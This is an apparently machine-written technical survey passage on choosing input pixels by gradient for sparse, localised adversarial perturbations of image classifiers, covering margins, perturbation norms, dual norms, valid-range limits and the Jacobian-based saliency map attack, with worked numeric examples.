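# Gradient-based selection of input points for localised adversarial perturbations

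## Classifiers, input gradients and ways to measure a change

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Some perturbations are faint patterns that cover the whole image, while localised ones alter only a few pixels or one small patch. Building a localised perturbation requires choosing which pixels to change. A common guide is the gradient, the set of derivatives that describe how the classifier's output responds to each number in the input. Researchers build such perturbations mainly to measure how much change a classifier can withstand.

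Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would push an image into a chosen class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Perturbations fitted to the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced this to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every coordinate of the input by the same small amount. This led to the opposite problem of changing as few points as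 possible when each change may be large. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), early methods for this included the saliency map attack, which picks pixels greedily, and the one-pixel attack, which finds them by evolutionary search.

### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has 1,024 points (the pixels) and 3,072 coordinates, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 an image has 50,176 points and 150,528 coordinates. In a time series, a point is one time step, and in a 3D scan it is one scanned location with its three position values.

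The network passes these numbers through a chain of layers. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write a three-layer network as $f(x) = f^{(3)}(f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, often called a "logit", and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

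Take an image of a cat, and suppose the scores are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for frog. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the example, the cat has a probability of 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. If a perturbation moves the scores to 2.2, 2.4 and −1, the margin drops to −0.2, the loss rises to 0.82, and the output becomes "dog".

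Both numbers measure how close the classifier is to an error, but only the margin has a fixed threshold. The cat's probability after the change is 0.44, which could easily be the highest among ten classes. Attacks may therefore use either number, or both in turn. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* follows the cross-entropy at first and switches to the margin once the margin is below 0.5.

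### The input gradient

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of the margin with respect to every coordinate of the image in one backward pass. Estimating these derivatives by slightly changing one coordinate at a time and rerunning the network would take 3,072 extra runs for a single CIFAR-10 image.

Backpropagation works by the chain rule. The forward pass computes the output of every layer and stores the values needed to compute the derivatives. The backward pass starts from the margin (or the loss) and moves from the last layer to the first, multiplying by the derivative of each layer. Each layer has one derivative with respect to its weights and another with respect to its input, which is the output of the previous layer. The backward pass uses the derivative with respect to the input to continue to the previous layer. At the first layer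 the input is the image itself, so the calculation ends with the derivative of the margin with respect to every coordinate of the image, which is called the input gradient.

Training holds the images fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the image to raise the loss or lower the margin. The same pass produces both gradients, but they can be quite different. For a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, the derivative with respect to the coordinate $x_i$ is $w_i$, while the derivative with respect to the weight $w_i$ is $x_i$. A black pixel, whose values are all zero, therefore contributes nothing to the weight gradient of this score, but changing it may change the score more than changing any other pixel would.

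Write $g_i$ for the derivative of the margin with respect to coordinate $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the change to that coordinate. Then

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If $g_i$ is −2 and the attacker raises the coordinate by 0.1, the predicted margin falls by 0.2. This prediction is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it holds only near the original image. That limitation matters for attacks on few points because a single pixel may change from black to white.

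The gradient takes little computation compared with the clumsy method. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so evaluating the network and its input gradient once is equivalent to three forward passes.

### Four sizes of one perturbation

Suppose a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image raises the red value of the top left pixel by 0.6, lowers that pixel's green value by 0.3, raises the blue value of the bottom right pixel by 0.2, and changes nothing else. There are four common ways to measure the size of this change.

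| Size | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changes that are not zero | 3 |
| ℓ1 | total of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.6 |

A limit on the ℓ∞ size caps the change to each coordinate but not the number of coordinates that change, while a limit on the ℓ0 size caps the number but not the size of each change. A limit on the ℓ1 size caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the example's total of 1.1 could be concentrated in three coordinates or spread evenly over all 3,072, at less than 0.0004 each. To distinguish such cases, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compute an effective support, which is the squared ℓ1 size divided by the squared ℓ2 size. For the three-coordinate example, this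 gives 1.21/0.49, or about 2.5. The value is below 3 because the changes are unequal, with the largest making up more than half of the total. If the same total were spread evenly over the whole image, the effective support would be 3,072.

The value of 3 for the ℓ0 size depends on a convention, because the three changed coordinates belong to only two pixels. In *$\sigma$-zero*, an attack that minimises the ℓ0 size, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) count coordinates, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) count pixels, of which the same image has 1,024, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its colour values changes. A perturbation of 24 coordinates might change all three colour values in 8 pixels or one value in each of 24 pixels, so the two counts can't be converted into each other, and a result for "24 changes" under one convention is little guide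 to results under the other. From here on, the support of a perturbation is the set of points it changes, and the budget k is the largest number of points an attack may change.

None of the four sizes depends on where the changes lie. If the second changed pixel in the example were next to the first instead of in the bottom right corner, every entry in the table would stay the same. A perturbation is sparse if it changes few points, and localised if the points it changes lie together in one or a few small regions. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) note that penalising the number of changed pixels generally leaves them scattered, and that an attack needs a further term that groups neighbours to form coherent regions. Both patterns have physical counterparts. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in an LED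 screen, which can be anywhere, and stickers on road signs, which cover one spot.

### The attacker's problem

Attackers pose the problem in two forms, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, sort the field accordingly. In the fixed-budget form the attacker may spend a given amount and tries to do as much damage as possible with it:

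$$\min_\delta\; m(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{size}(\delta) \le \text{budget}.$$

In the minimum-norm form the attacker insists on an error and looks for the cheapest one:

$$\min_\delta\; \text{size}(\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x+\delta) < 0.$$

In both forms, the changed image must remain valid, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. An exact solution of the minimum-norm problem would also answer the fixed-budget question for every budget, since the attack succeeds exactly when the budget is at least as large as the smallest successful change. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for neural networks of useful size, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated one by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the class they wanted. They searched for the smallest weight on size that still produced a successful change.

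When size means the number of points changed, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours. No attack can try them all, but an attack can use the input gradient to find promising pixels.

The fast gradient sign method solves the fixed-budget problem for the ℓ∞ size, under the assumption that the loss is linear near the image. With $J$ for the loss and $\epsilon$ for the cap on each coordinate, the perturbation is

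$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Each coordinate adds its derivative times its change to the predicted rise in the loss. Under the cap, this product is largest when the coordinate changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the derivative's sign, so every coordinate with a non-zero derivative moves by the full $\epsilon$. The predicted rise is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, or $\epsilon a n$ for $n$ coordinates with an average absolute derivative of $a$. This grows with the number of coordinates, while the largest change stays at $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $a$ is 0.05, each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image adds only 0.0005 on average, but all 3,072 together add about 1.5.

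Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain adversarial examples in general, arguing that networks are linear enough for many tiny changes to add up to a large one. Their results were consistent with this. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. An attack on few points is harder because nearly all of the sum's terms are gone and the remaining ones have to be much larger.

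The attack described so far is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, as when Szegedy and colleagues altered a range of photographs so that they were classified as "ostrich". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the fast gradient sign method, which differ only slightly. The untargeted version takes a step that increases the loss for the correct class, while the targeted version takes a step that decreases the loss for the target class. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, since every perturbation that reaches the target class is also an untargeted success.

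All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's structure and weights, and can compute gradients by backpropagation. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, and must estimate derivatives from repeated runs or search without them. White-box access is the sensible assumption for measuring robustness, even though a real adversary may not have it, because the aim is to find the worst case and the person measuring normally has the model.

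### Measuring success

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack turns 720 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, which is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The two do not add up to 100% because the 100 images that were wrong from the start are included in the total for robust accuracy but not for the success rate. Shirian and colleagues define the success rate this way, but *AttackBench* counts images that were wrong from the start as successes that needed no change, which would give 82% for the same experiment.

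Robust accuracy should be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but an experiment can only measure the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers, state that such figures are upper bounds, since a poor attack makes a model look robust. For this reason they excluded classifiers whose input gradient is zero nearly everywhere, which defeat gradient-based attacks without, in general, being much harder to fool. The original leaderboards covered perturbations limited in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size and ordinary image corruptions such as noise. They had no category for changes to a few points, but researchers regularly use the models to test few-point attacks.

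Many of those models are robust because of adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training images and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

With or without such training, a model has one true robust accuracy for each budget, and its accuracy under any attack within that budget can't be lower than this true value. If two attacks with the same budget leave 40% and 30% of the images correctly classified, the model's robust accuracy is at most 30%, and the first attack missed some perturbations that cause misclassification.

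## Why changing fewer points requires larger changes

An attack that changes fewer points has to change each of them more. The linear approximation of the margin is enough to work out how much more. The simplest case is a greyscale image, where every point has a single coordinate. Let the margin be $m$, and number the coordinates by the magnitude of their derivatives, so that $|g_1|$ is the largest. If an attack moves the first $k$ coordinates by the same amount $t$, each in the direction that lowers the margin, the predicted drop is $t\,G_k$, where

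$$G_k = |g_1| + |g_2| + \dots + |g_k|.$$

The margin therefore reaches zero at $t = m/G_k$. No other set of $k$ coordinates has a larger sum, so no other set can bring the margin to zero with a smaller equal change. The same reasoning applies to colour images. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, considered attacks on a single group of coordinates, such as the three colour values of a pixel, and found that the best group has the largest sum of gradient magnitudes.

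Adding a coordinate never decreases $G_k$, so the ℓ∞ size, $m/G_k$, never increases with $k$. The ℓ1 size is $k\,m/G_k$, which is the margin divided by the average magnitude of the selected coordinates. Each new coordinate's magnitude is no larger than those already selected, so adding it cannot raise the average or reduce the ℓ1 size.

The ℓ2 size of equal changes is $\sqrt{k}\,m/G_k$, which can move either way. For this size it is better to move each coordinate in proportion to its derivative. Setting $\delta_i = -\lambda g_i$ gives a predicted drop of $\lambda(g_1^2 + \dots + g_k^2)$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that this equals $m$ gives an ℓ2 size of

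$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + \dots + g_k^2}},$$

the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the selected part of the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no shorter change to the same coordinates has the same predicted drop. This size never rises with $k$.

Suppose there are five coordinates with gradient magnitudes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the margin is 2.

| Coordinates changed | Equal change to each (ℓ∞ size) | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ2 size with proportional changes |
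|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.280 | 0.216 |

Changing one coordinate instead of five doubles the largest change, from 0.125 to 0.25, but cuts the total change by more than half. When all selected coordinates change by the same amount, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation falls when the second coordinate is added and rises when the third is added. Adding a coordinate lowers the ℓ2 size only if its gradient magnitude is more than roughly half the average of those already selected. The exact threshold is $(\sqrt{1+1/k}-1)\,G_k$, which is 3.3 for the second coordinate and 2.7 for the third.

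Proportional changes to all five coordinates are 0.186, 0.093, 0.047, 0.023 and 0.023. The ℓ0 size is 5, but the effective support is only about 3 because the last two changes are so small. Including the last two coordinates reduces the ℓ2 size only from 0.218 to 0.216.

The steepness of the trade-off depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread. If all five magnitudes were 3.2, with the same sum of 16, changing one coordinate alone would require moving it by 0.625, five times as far as each moves when all five change. The total change would be 0.625 for every $k$. If the first coordinate had a magnitude of 16 and the others had zero, the first would have to move by 0.125 and changing the others would not help.

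### Dual norms

If the margin is a linear function of the input, the largest drop that a perturbation of size 1 can produce is called the dual norm of the gradient. Its value depends on how size is measured. The best perturbation of any other size is the one that produces this drop, scaled to that size.

- Under a limit on the ℓ1 size, a unit of change removes at most $|g_1|$, so the best perturbation puts everything into the first coordinate. The dual norm is the largest gradient magnitude, here 8.
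- Under a limit on the ℓ2 size, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient. The dual norm is the gradient's Euclidean length, here 9.27.
- Under a limit on the ℓ∞ size, the best perturbation is the fast gradient sign step. The dual norm is the sum of the magnitudes, here 16.

Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the smallest size that brings the predicted margin to zero: 0.25 in ℓ1, 0.216 in ℓ2 and 0.125 in ℓ∞. These sizes aren't directly comparable, since an ℓ∞ size of 0.125 here means a total change of 0.625. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) pointed out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the result is exact for linear classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) perturbed training images with all three kinds of step, each of which needs only one gradient.

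There is also a continuum between these cases. For a limit on the ℓp size, where the changes are raised to the power $p$ before adding them up, Balda and colleagues give the best perturbation as

$$\delta_i \propto -\,\text{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The exponent $q-1$ is 0 for ℓ∞, so every coordinate with a non-zero derivative moves equally, and 1 for ℓ2. At $p = 1.5$ it is 2, so a coordinate with half the gradient magnitude of another moves a quarter as far. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes move noticeably. Coordinates that tie for the largest magnitude can split the ℓ1 budget in any way, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. A perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 total therefore does not always change the fewest points.

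The ℓ0 size has no dual norm in this sense, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the number of coordinates it changes. If changes could be arbitrarily large, an attack on a linear function would need only one point, since any coordinate with a non-zero derivative could produce the required change in output by itself. The weakest coordinate in the example would have to move by 2 to do this, twice the range from black to white. The number of points an attack needs therefore depends on how far each of them can move.

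### The valid range

A coordinate with a value of 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1. The room available to coordinate $i$, written $r_i$, is $x_i$ if lowering the coordinate reduces the margin and $1 - x_i$ if raising it does. Changing coordinate $i$ can reduce the margin by at most $|g_i|\,r_i$.

Suppose the five coordinates in the example can change by at most 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively. The first coordinate still has the largest derivative, but changing it can now reduce the margin by at most 0.8. Changing the second can reduce it by up to 3.6, which is more than the whole margin. The best perturbation now depends on which measure of size the attacker wants to minimise.

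| What the attacker minimises | Changes to the five coordinates | Points | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 size | 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 size | 0.1, 0.218, 0.109, 0.055, 0.055 | 5 | 0.536 | 0.275 | 0.218 |
| ℓ∞ size | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.316 | 0.15 |

To change the fewest points, the attacker ranks coordinates by gradient magnitude times available room and takes them from the top until their combined capacity covers the margin. The second coordinate is enough on its own, with a change of 0.5. This isn't the smallest total change, because each unit of change to the first coordinate removes twice as much from the margin. Moving the first coordinate through all of its room removes 0.8, and the second can remove the remaining 1.2 with a change of 0.3. Using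 both points therefore lowers the total change from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the valid range, an extra point could never lower the total.

Hein and Andriushchenko published algorithms for the other three rows of the table. To minimise the total change, the algorithm takes the coordinates in order of gradient magnitude, largest first, and moves each to the end of its range, except the last, which moves only as far as needed. To minimise the ℓ2 size, it changes each coordinate in proportion to its derivative. For the ℓ∞ size, it moves every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. In both of these cases, a coordinate stops when it reaches the end of its range, and the others move further to compensate. Sorting the coordinates is the slowest step, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the image. If moving every coordinate to the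 end of its range removes less than the margin, the linear problem has no solution.

The method solves the problem once for every wrong class and keeps the solution with the smallest total change, because the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach. Suppose a photograph's score for "dog" is 1 below its score for "cat", and its score for "frog" is 4 below. If the largest derivative of the score difference is 2 for the dog and 10 for the frog, and the pixel values can change enough without leaving their allowed range, reaching "dog" takes a total change of 0.5 but reaching "frog" takes only 0.4.

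The valid range also matters when the total change is fixed and the aim is to do the most damage. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, used an ℓ1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10. Without the valid range, the best step under the linear approximation would move one coordinate by 12, but no coordinate can move by more than 1. Within the range, the best step again takes coordinates in order of gradient magnitude and moves each as far as it can go until the total reaches the limit. Croce and Hein calculated that for images with uniformly random values, this step changes on average more than twice as many coordinates as the ℓ1 limit, or more than 24 of the 3,072 at a limit of 12. The factor of two arises because a random coordinate has on average half the range left to move through.

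A cap on the change to any single coordinate limits how much room every coordinate has to move. In the example without the valid range, a cap of 0.2 lets one coordinate remove at most 1.6, so the attack needs two coordinates. With a cap of 0.15 it needs three. With a cap of 0.1 it fails even with all five, because together they remove only 1.6.

### Larger images

Goodfellow and colleagues held the average derivative constant, so the effect they predicted from many tiny changes grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this assumption in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). Before training, engineers normally give a network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs each unit receives. This keeps the signal from growing or shrinking from layer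 to layer, but it also makes typical weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$ when a unit has $d$ inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in networks with such weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the derivative of a score with respect to a typical image coordinate also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The sum of the magnitudes of all $d$ derivatives therefore grows as $\sqrt{d}$, while the Euclidean length of the gradient stays about the same. The proof hardly depends on how the layers are arranged.

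An ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this estimate a typical derivative is seven times smaller. For the same margin, a change to a fixed number of typical coordinates therefore has to be seven times larger, while an equal change to all coordinates can be seven times smaller. The estimate probably overstates the change a few-point attack needs, because such an attack picks the coordinates with the largest derivatives. The theorems do not cover how those derivatives scale.

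Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger images make networks more vulnerable under every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, because they let the perturbation budget grow with the image. Their ℓ1 budget is proportional to $d$, which more than offsets the smaller derivatives. An attacker limited to 20 points at any resolution gets no such increase.

The theorems hold only for untrained networks, so the experiments also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components still grew roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

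High dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable, which is evidence against an explanation based on linearity. The dual norms make this less surprising, because the required change depends on the margin as well as the gradient. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that in many dimensions, a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction is likely to have a small ratio of score to weight length. Training could produce weights with a much larger ratio.

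### How few coordinates can be enough

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) concluded that an attack needs to change about as many coordinates as there are classes if each coordinate can take any value. This holds even for a targeted attack that reproduces every score of another image.

The argument relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the scores are linear functions of the image. With ten classes there are ten scores, and ten coordinates give the attacker ten unknowns to control them with. The attack works as follows:

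1. Choose an image of the target class and draw a straight line to it from the original image. The network's scores along this line form a path of straight segments.
2. Choose ten coordinates and hold all others fixed.
3. Solve ten linear equations for the change to these coordinates that moves the scores along the path.
4. Follow that direction until a unit switches or the path bends, then set up the new equations and continue.

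The attack may cross a huge number of pieces, but its ℓ0 size stays at ten because it keeps changing the same ten coordinates. It can get stuck when crossing into a new piece reverses the direction it needs to take, and an eleventh coordinate provides a way around this. On handwritten digits, Shamir and colleagues found no solution with 10 pixels, but by changing 11 of the 784 they turned the scores of a "7" into those of any other digit.

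This attack changes the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images, rather than pixels selected using the gradient. In theory, almost any 11 would work if there were no limit on the size of the changes. But the choice of pixels affects how far their values have to move, and in this attack they may leave the valid range. Changing more pixels by smaller amounts would be one way to keep the values within that range, but the paper leaves the trade-off between the number of pixels and the size of the changes as an open question.

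A simpler case in the same paper shows why it helps to have many coordinates to choose from. Twenty random planes divide the input space into regions, and the attacker wants to reach a particular region. Increasing a coordinate pushes the input towards one side or the other of each plane, so there are $2^{20}$ possible patterns. The attacker needs an input with about a million coordinates to find a single coordinate with exactly the right pattern. If two coordinates may change, an input with somewhat more than 250 coordinates is typically enough, because there are many pairs and the changes to each pair can be combined in different proportions.

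### Where the linear approximation fails

All the formulas based on $G_k$ and the dual norms use the gradient at the original image. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that for a smooth loss, the sign step and the proportional step are the best possible up to an error that grows with the square of their size. Similarly, if the margin's second derivative is at most $M$ in every direction, the predicted margin is off by at most $\tfrac12 M$ times the squared ℓ2 size of the perturbation.

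This bound on the error is larger when the change is concentrated in fewer coordinates. If all gradient magnitudes are equal, the squared ℓ2 size needed to remove a given margin is inversely proportional to the number of coordinates changed. Changing 24 coordinates instead of all 3,072 therefore makes the bound 128 times larger. The actual error may be far below the bound, and it may even help the attacker.

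In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until a unit switches. Suppose the first coordinate in the example affects the margin through a single unit, and this unit drops to zero after a change of 0.1. According to the gradient, moving the coordinate by 0.25 would remove the whole margin of 2, but it removes only 0.8. The coordinate stops contributing, just as it would if it had reached the limit of its valid range. The attacker can calculate the distance to that limit from the image, but can't tell from the gradient when the unit will switch. Coordinates can also interact, because changing one pixel may switch off a unit through which its neighbour acts. The sum $G_k$ then includes an effect that no longer exists.

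Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient explained most of the vulnerability in their experiments, but the attacks in that comparison changed each coordinate by at most 0.5% of the pixel range. Their result is good evidence about the effect of tiny changes across a whole image, but weak evidence about the effect of changing a pixel from black to white.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound that also holds for smooth non-linear classifiers. It uses the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere within a chosen distance $R$ of the original image, rather than the norm at the image itself. For the ℓ1 size, this is the largest derivative of the margin with respect to any single coordinate. If the margin over every other class is at least 2 and no such derivative exceeds 10 within an ℓ1 distance of 0.25, then no perturbation with an ℓ1 size below 0.2 can cause an error. The estimate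 from the original gradient alone was 0.25. However, the largest gradient in a neighbourhood is hard to find, and they computed the bound only for the ℓ2 size and for simple classifiers, such as networks with one hidden layer.

An attacker can check a perturbation by running the network on the changed image. Hein and Andriushchenko do this because their linear solution doesn't guarantee an error on a non-linear classifier. They use a binary search over the drop in the margin that the solution has to achieve, to find the value at which the perturbed image lies on the boundary between two classes.

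## Ranking points by their gradient

The input gradient of a colour image contains three derivatives for every pixel. An attack that selects whole pixels has to combine these three numbers into one score and sort the pixels by it. For a CIFAR-10 image, this turns 3,072 derivatives into an ordered list of 1,024 pixels. Several scores are possible, and they can put different pixels at the top.

### Combining the three colours

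The simplest score adds up the magnitudes of a pixel's derivatives. Another takes only the largest of the three. A third, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for pixels that an attack might add, multiplies each magnitude by the room the coordinate has left:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c |g_{ic}|\,r_{ic},$$

where $c$ runs over the colours of pixel $i$ and $r_{ic}$ is the room in the direction that lowers the margin. The score is the predicted drop in the margin when the pixel takes its best possible colour.

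Here are the scores for three pixels.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue values | Derivatives of the margin | Sum of magnitudes | Largest magnitude | Gradient times room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −3, −3, −3 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | −7, −0.5, −0.5 | 8 | 7 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 |

Each score ranks a different pixel first. A has the largest sum, but it can contribute little because it would have to become lighter and is already almost white. C has the smallest derivatives, but it would have to become darker and has plenty of room to do so.

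The right score depends on how the attack may change each chosen pixel. If a cap limits every coordinate to a change of 0.1, all the coordinates in the table have room for it, so the predicted drops are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. Ranking by the sum gives the same order. With a cap as small as 4/255, or about 0.016, the valid range rarely affects the ranking. Without a cap, the best order is C, B, A. Ranking by the largest magnitude suits an attacker with a small ℓ1 budget, because a total change of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.7 when applied to B's red value, but by at most 0.3 when applied to A.

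The same approach works for units larger than pixels. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) uses gradient magnitudes to find the most influential blocks of an image and limits the number of blocks an attack may change.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The margin involves only the correct class and its strongest rival. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer may also need to know how a pixel affects the remaining classes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues built a ranking for this purpose in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), is the historical starting point for choosing pixels by their gradient.

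JSMA begins by computing the derivative of every class output $F_j$ with respect to every coordinate $x_i$. These derivatives form a Jacobian matrix, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and ten possible classes, it has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues computed it layer by layer from the input to the output, but backpropagation gives the same numbers.

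For a target class $t$, the attack needs only two numbers per coordinate, the effect on the target and the total effect on all other classes:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Two backward passes are enough to obtain these for the whole image, one from the target's output and one from the sum of the others. The saliency of a coordinate that the attack may raise is

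$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ or } \beta_i > 0,\\ \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sign conditions exclude any coordinate whose increase would lower the target's output or raise the total of the other outputs. A second map reverses both conditions to identify coordinates to decrease.

The multiplication favours pixels that both raise the target class's output and lower the total of the other classes. A pixel with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = -0.1$ has a saliency of 0.8, while one with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -2$ has a saliency of 4. But the first pixel increases the target's lead over the total of the other classes by about twice as much.

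To apply the formula to the three pixels above, suppose cat is the correct class, dog is both the target and the strongest rival, and frog is the only other class. Suppose also that the attack lightens all three colours of a pixel equally, so we add their derivatives.

| Pixel | Effect on cat | Effect on dog (α) | Effect on frog | Cat and frog together (β) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
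| B | −6 | 2 | −1 | −7 | 14 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

JSMA picks B. It excludes C because C would have to become darker, though the map for lowering coordinates would give C a saliency of 10. It excludes A because the frog's score rises by more than the cat's falls. Excluding A is questionable, since the dog's score rises by 8 and so gains on both rivals. The dog has to beat each of the other classes separately, so the total of their scores does not matter.

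The choice of output also affects the map. Papernot and colleagues used the ten scores before softmax because the derivatives of the probabilities were too extreme to give a good ranking. Another reason to avoid probabilities is that they always add up to one, so any gain for the target is matched by an equal total loss for the other classes, and $\beta_i$ is always $-\alpha_i$. The saliency then reduces to $\alpha_i^2$, and the other classes add no information. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls the version that uses scores JSMA-Z and the version that uses probabilities JSMA-F. It also notes that Papernot and colleagues switched to probabilities when they attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on another's probabilities.

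### Searching for pairs

Very few pixels satisfy both sign conditions on their own, so JSMA searches for pairs. It sums α and β separately over the two pixels and applies the conditions to the totals. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes with a saliency of about 26.6.

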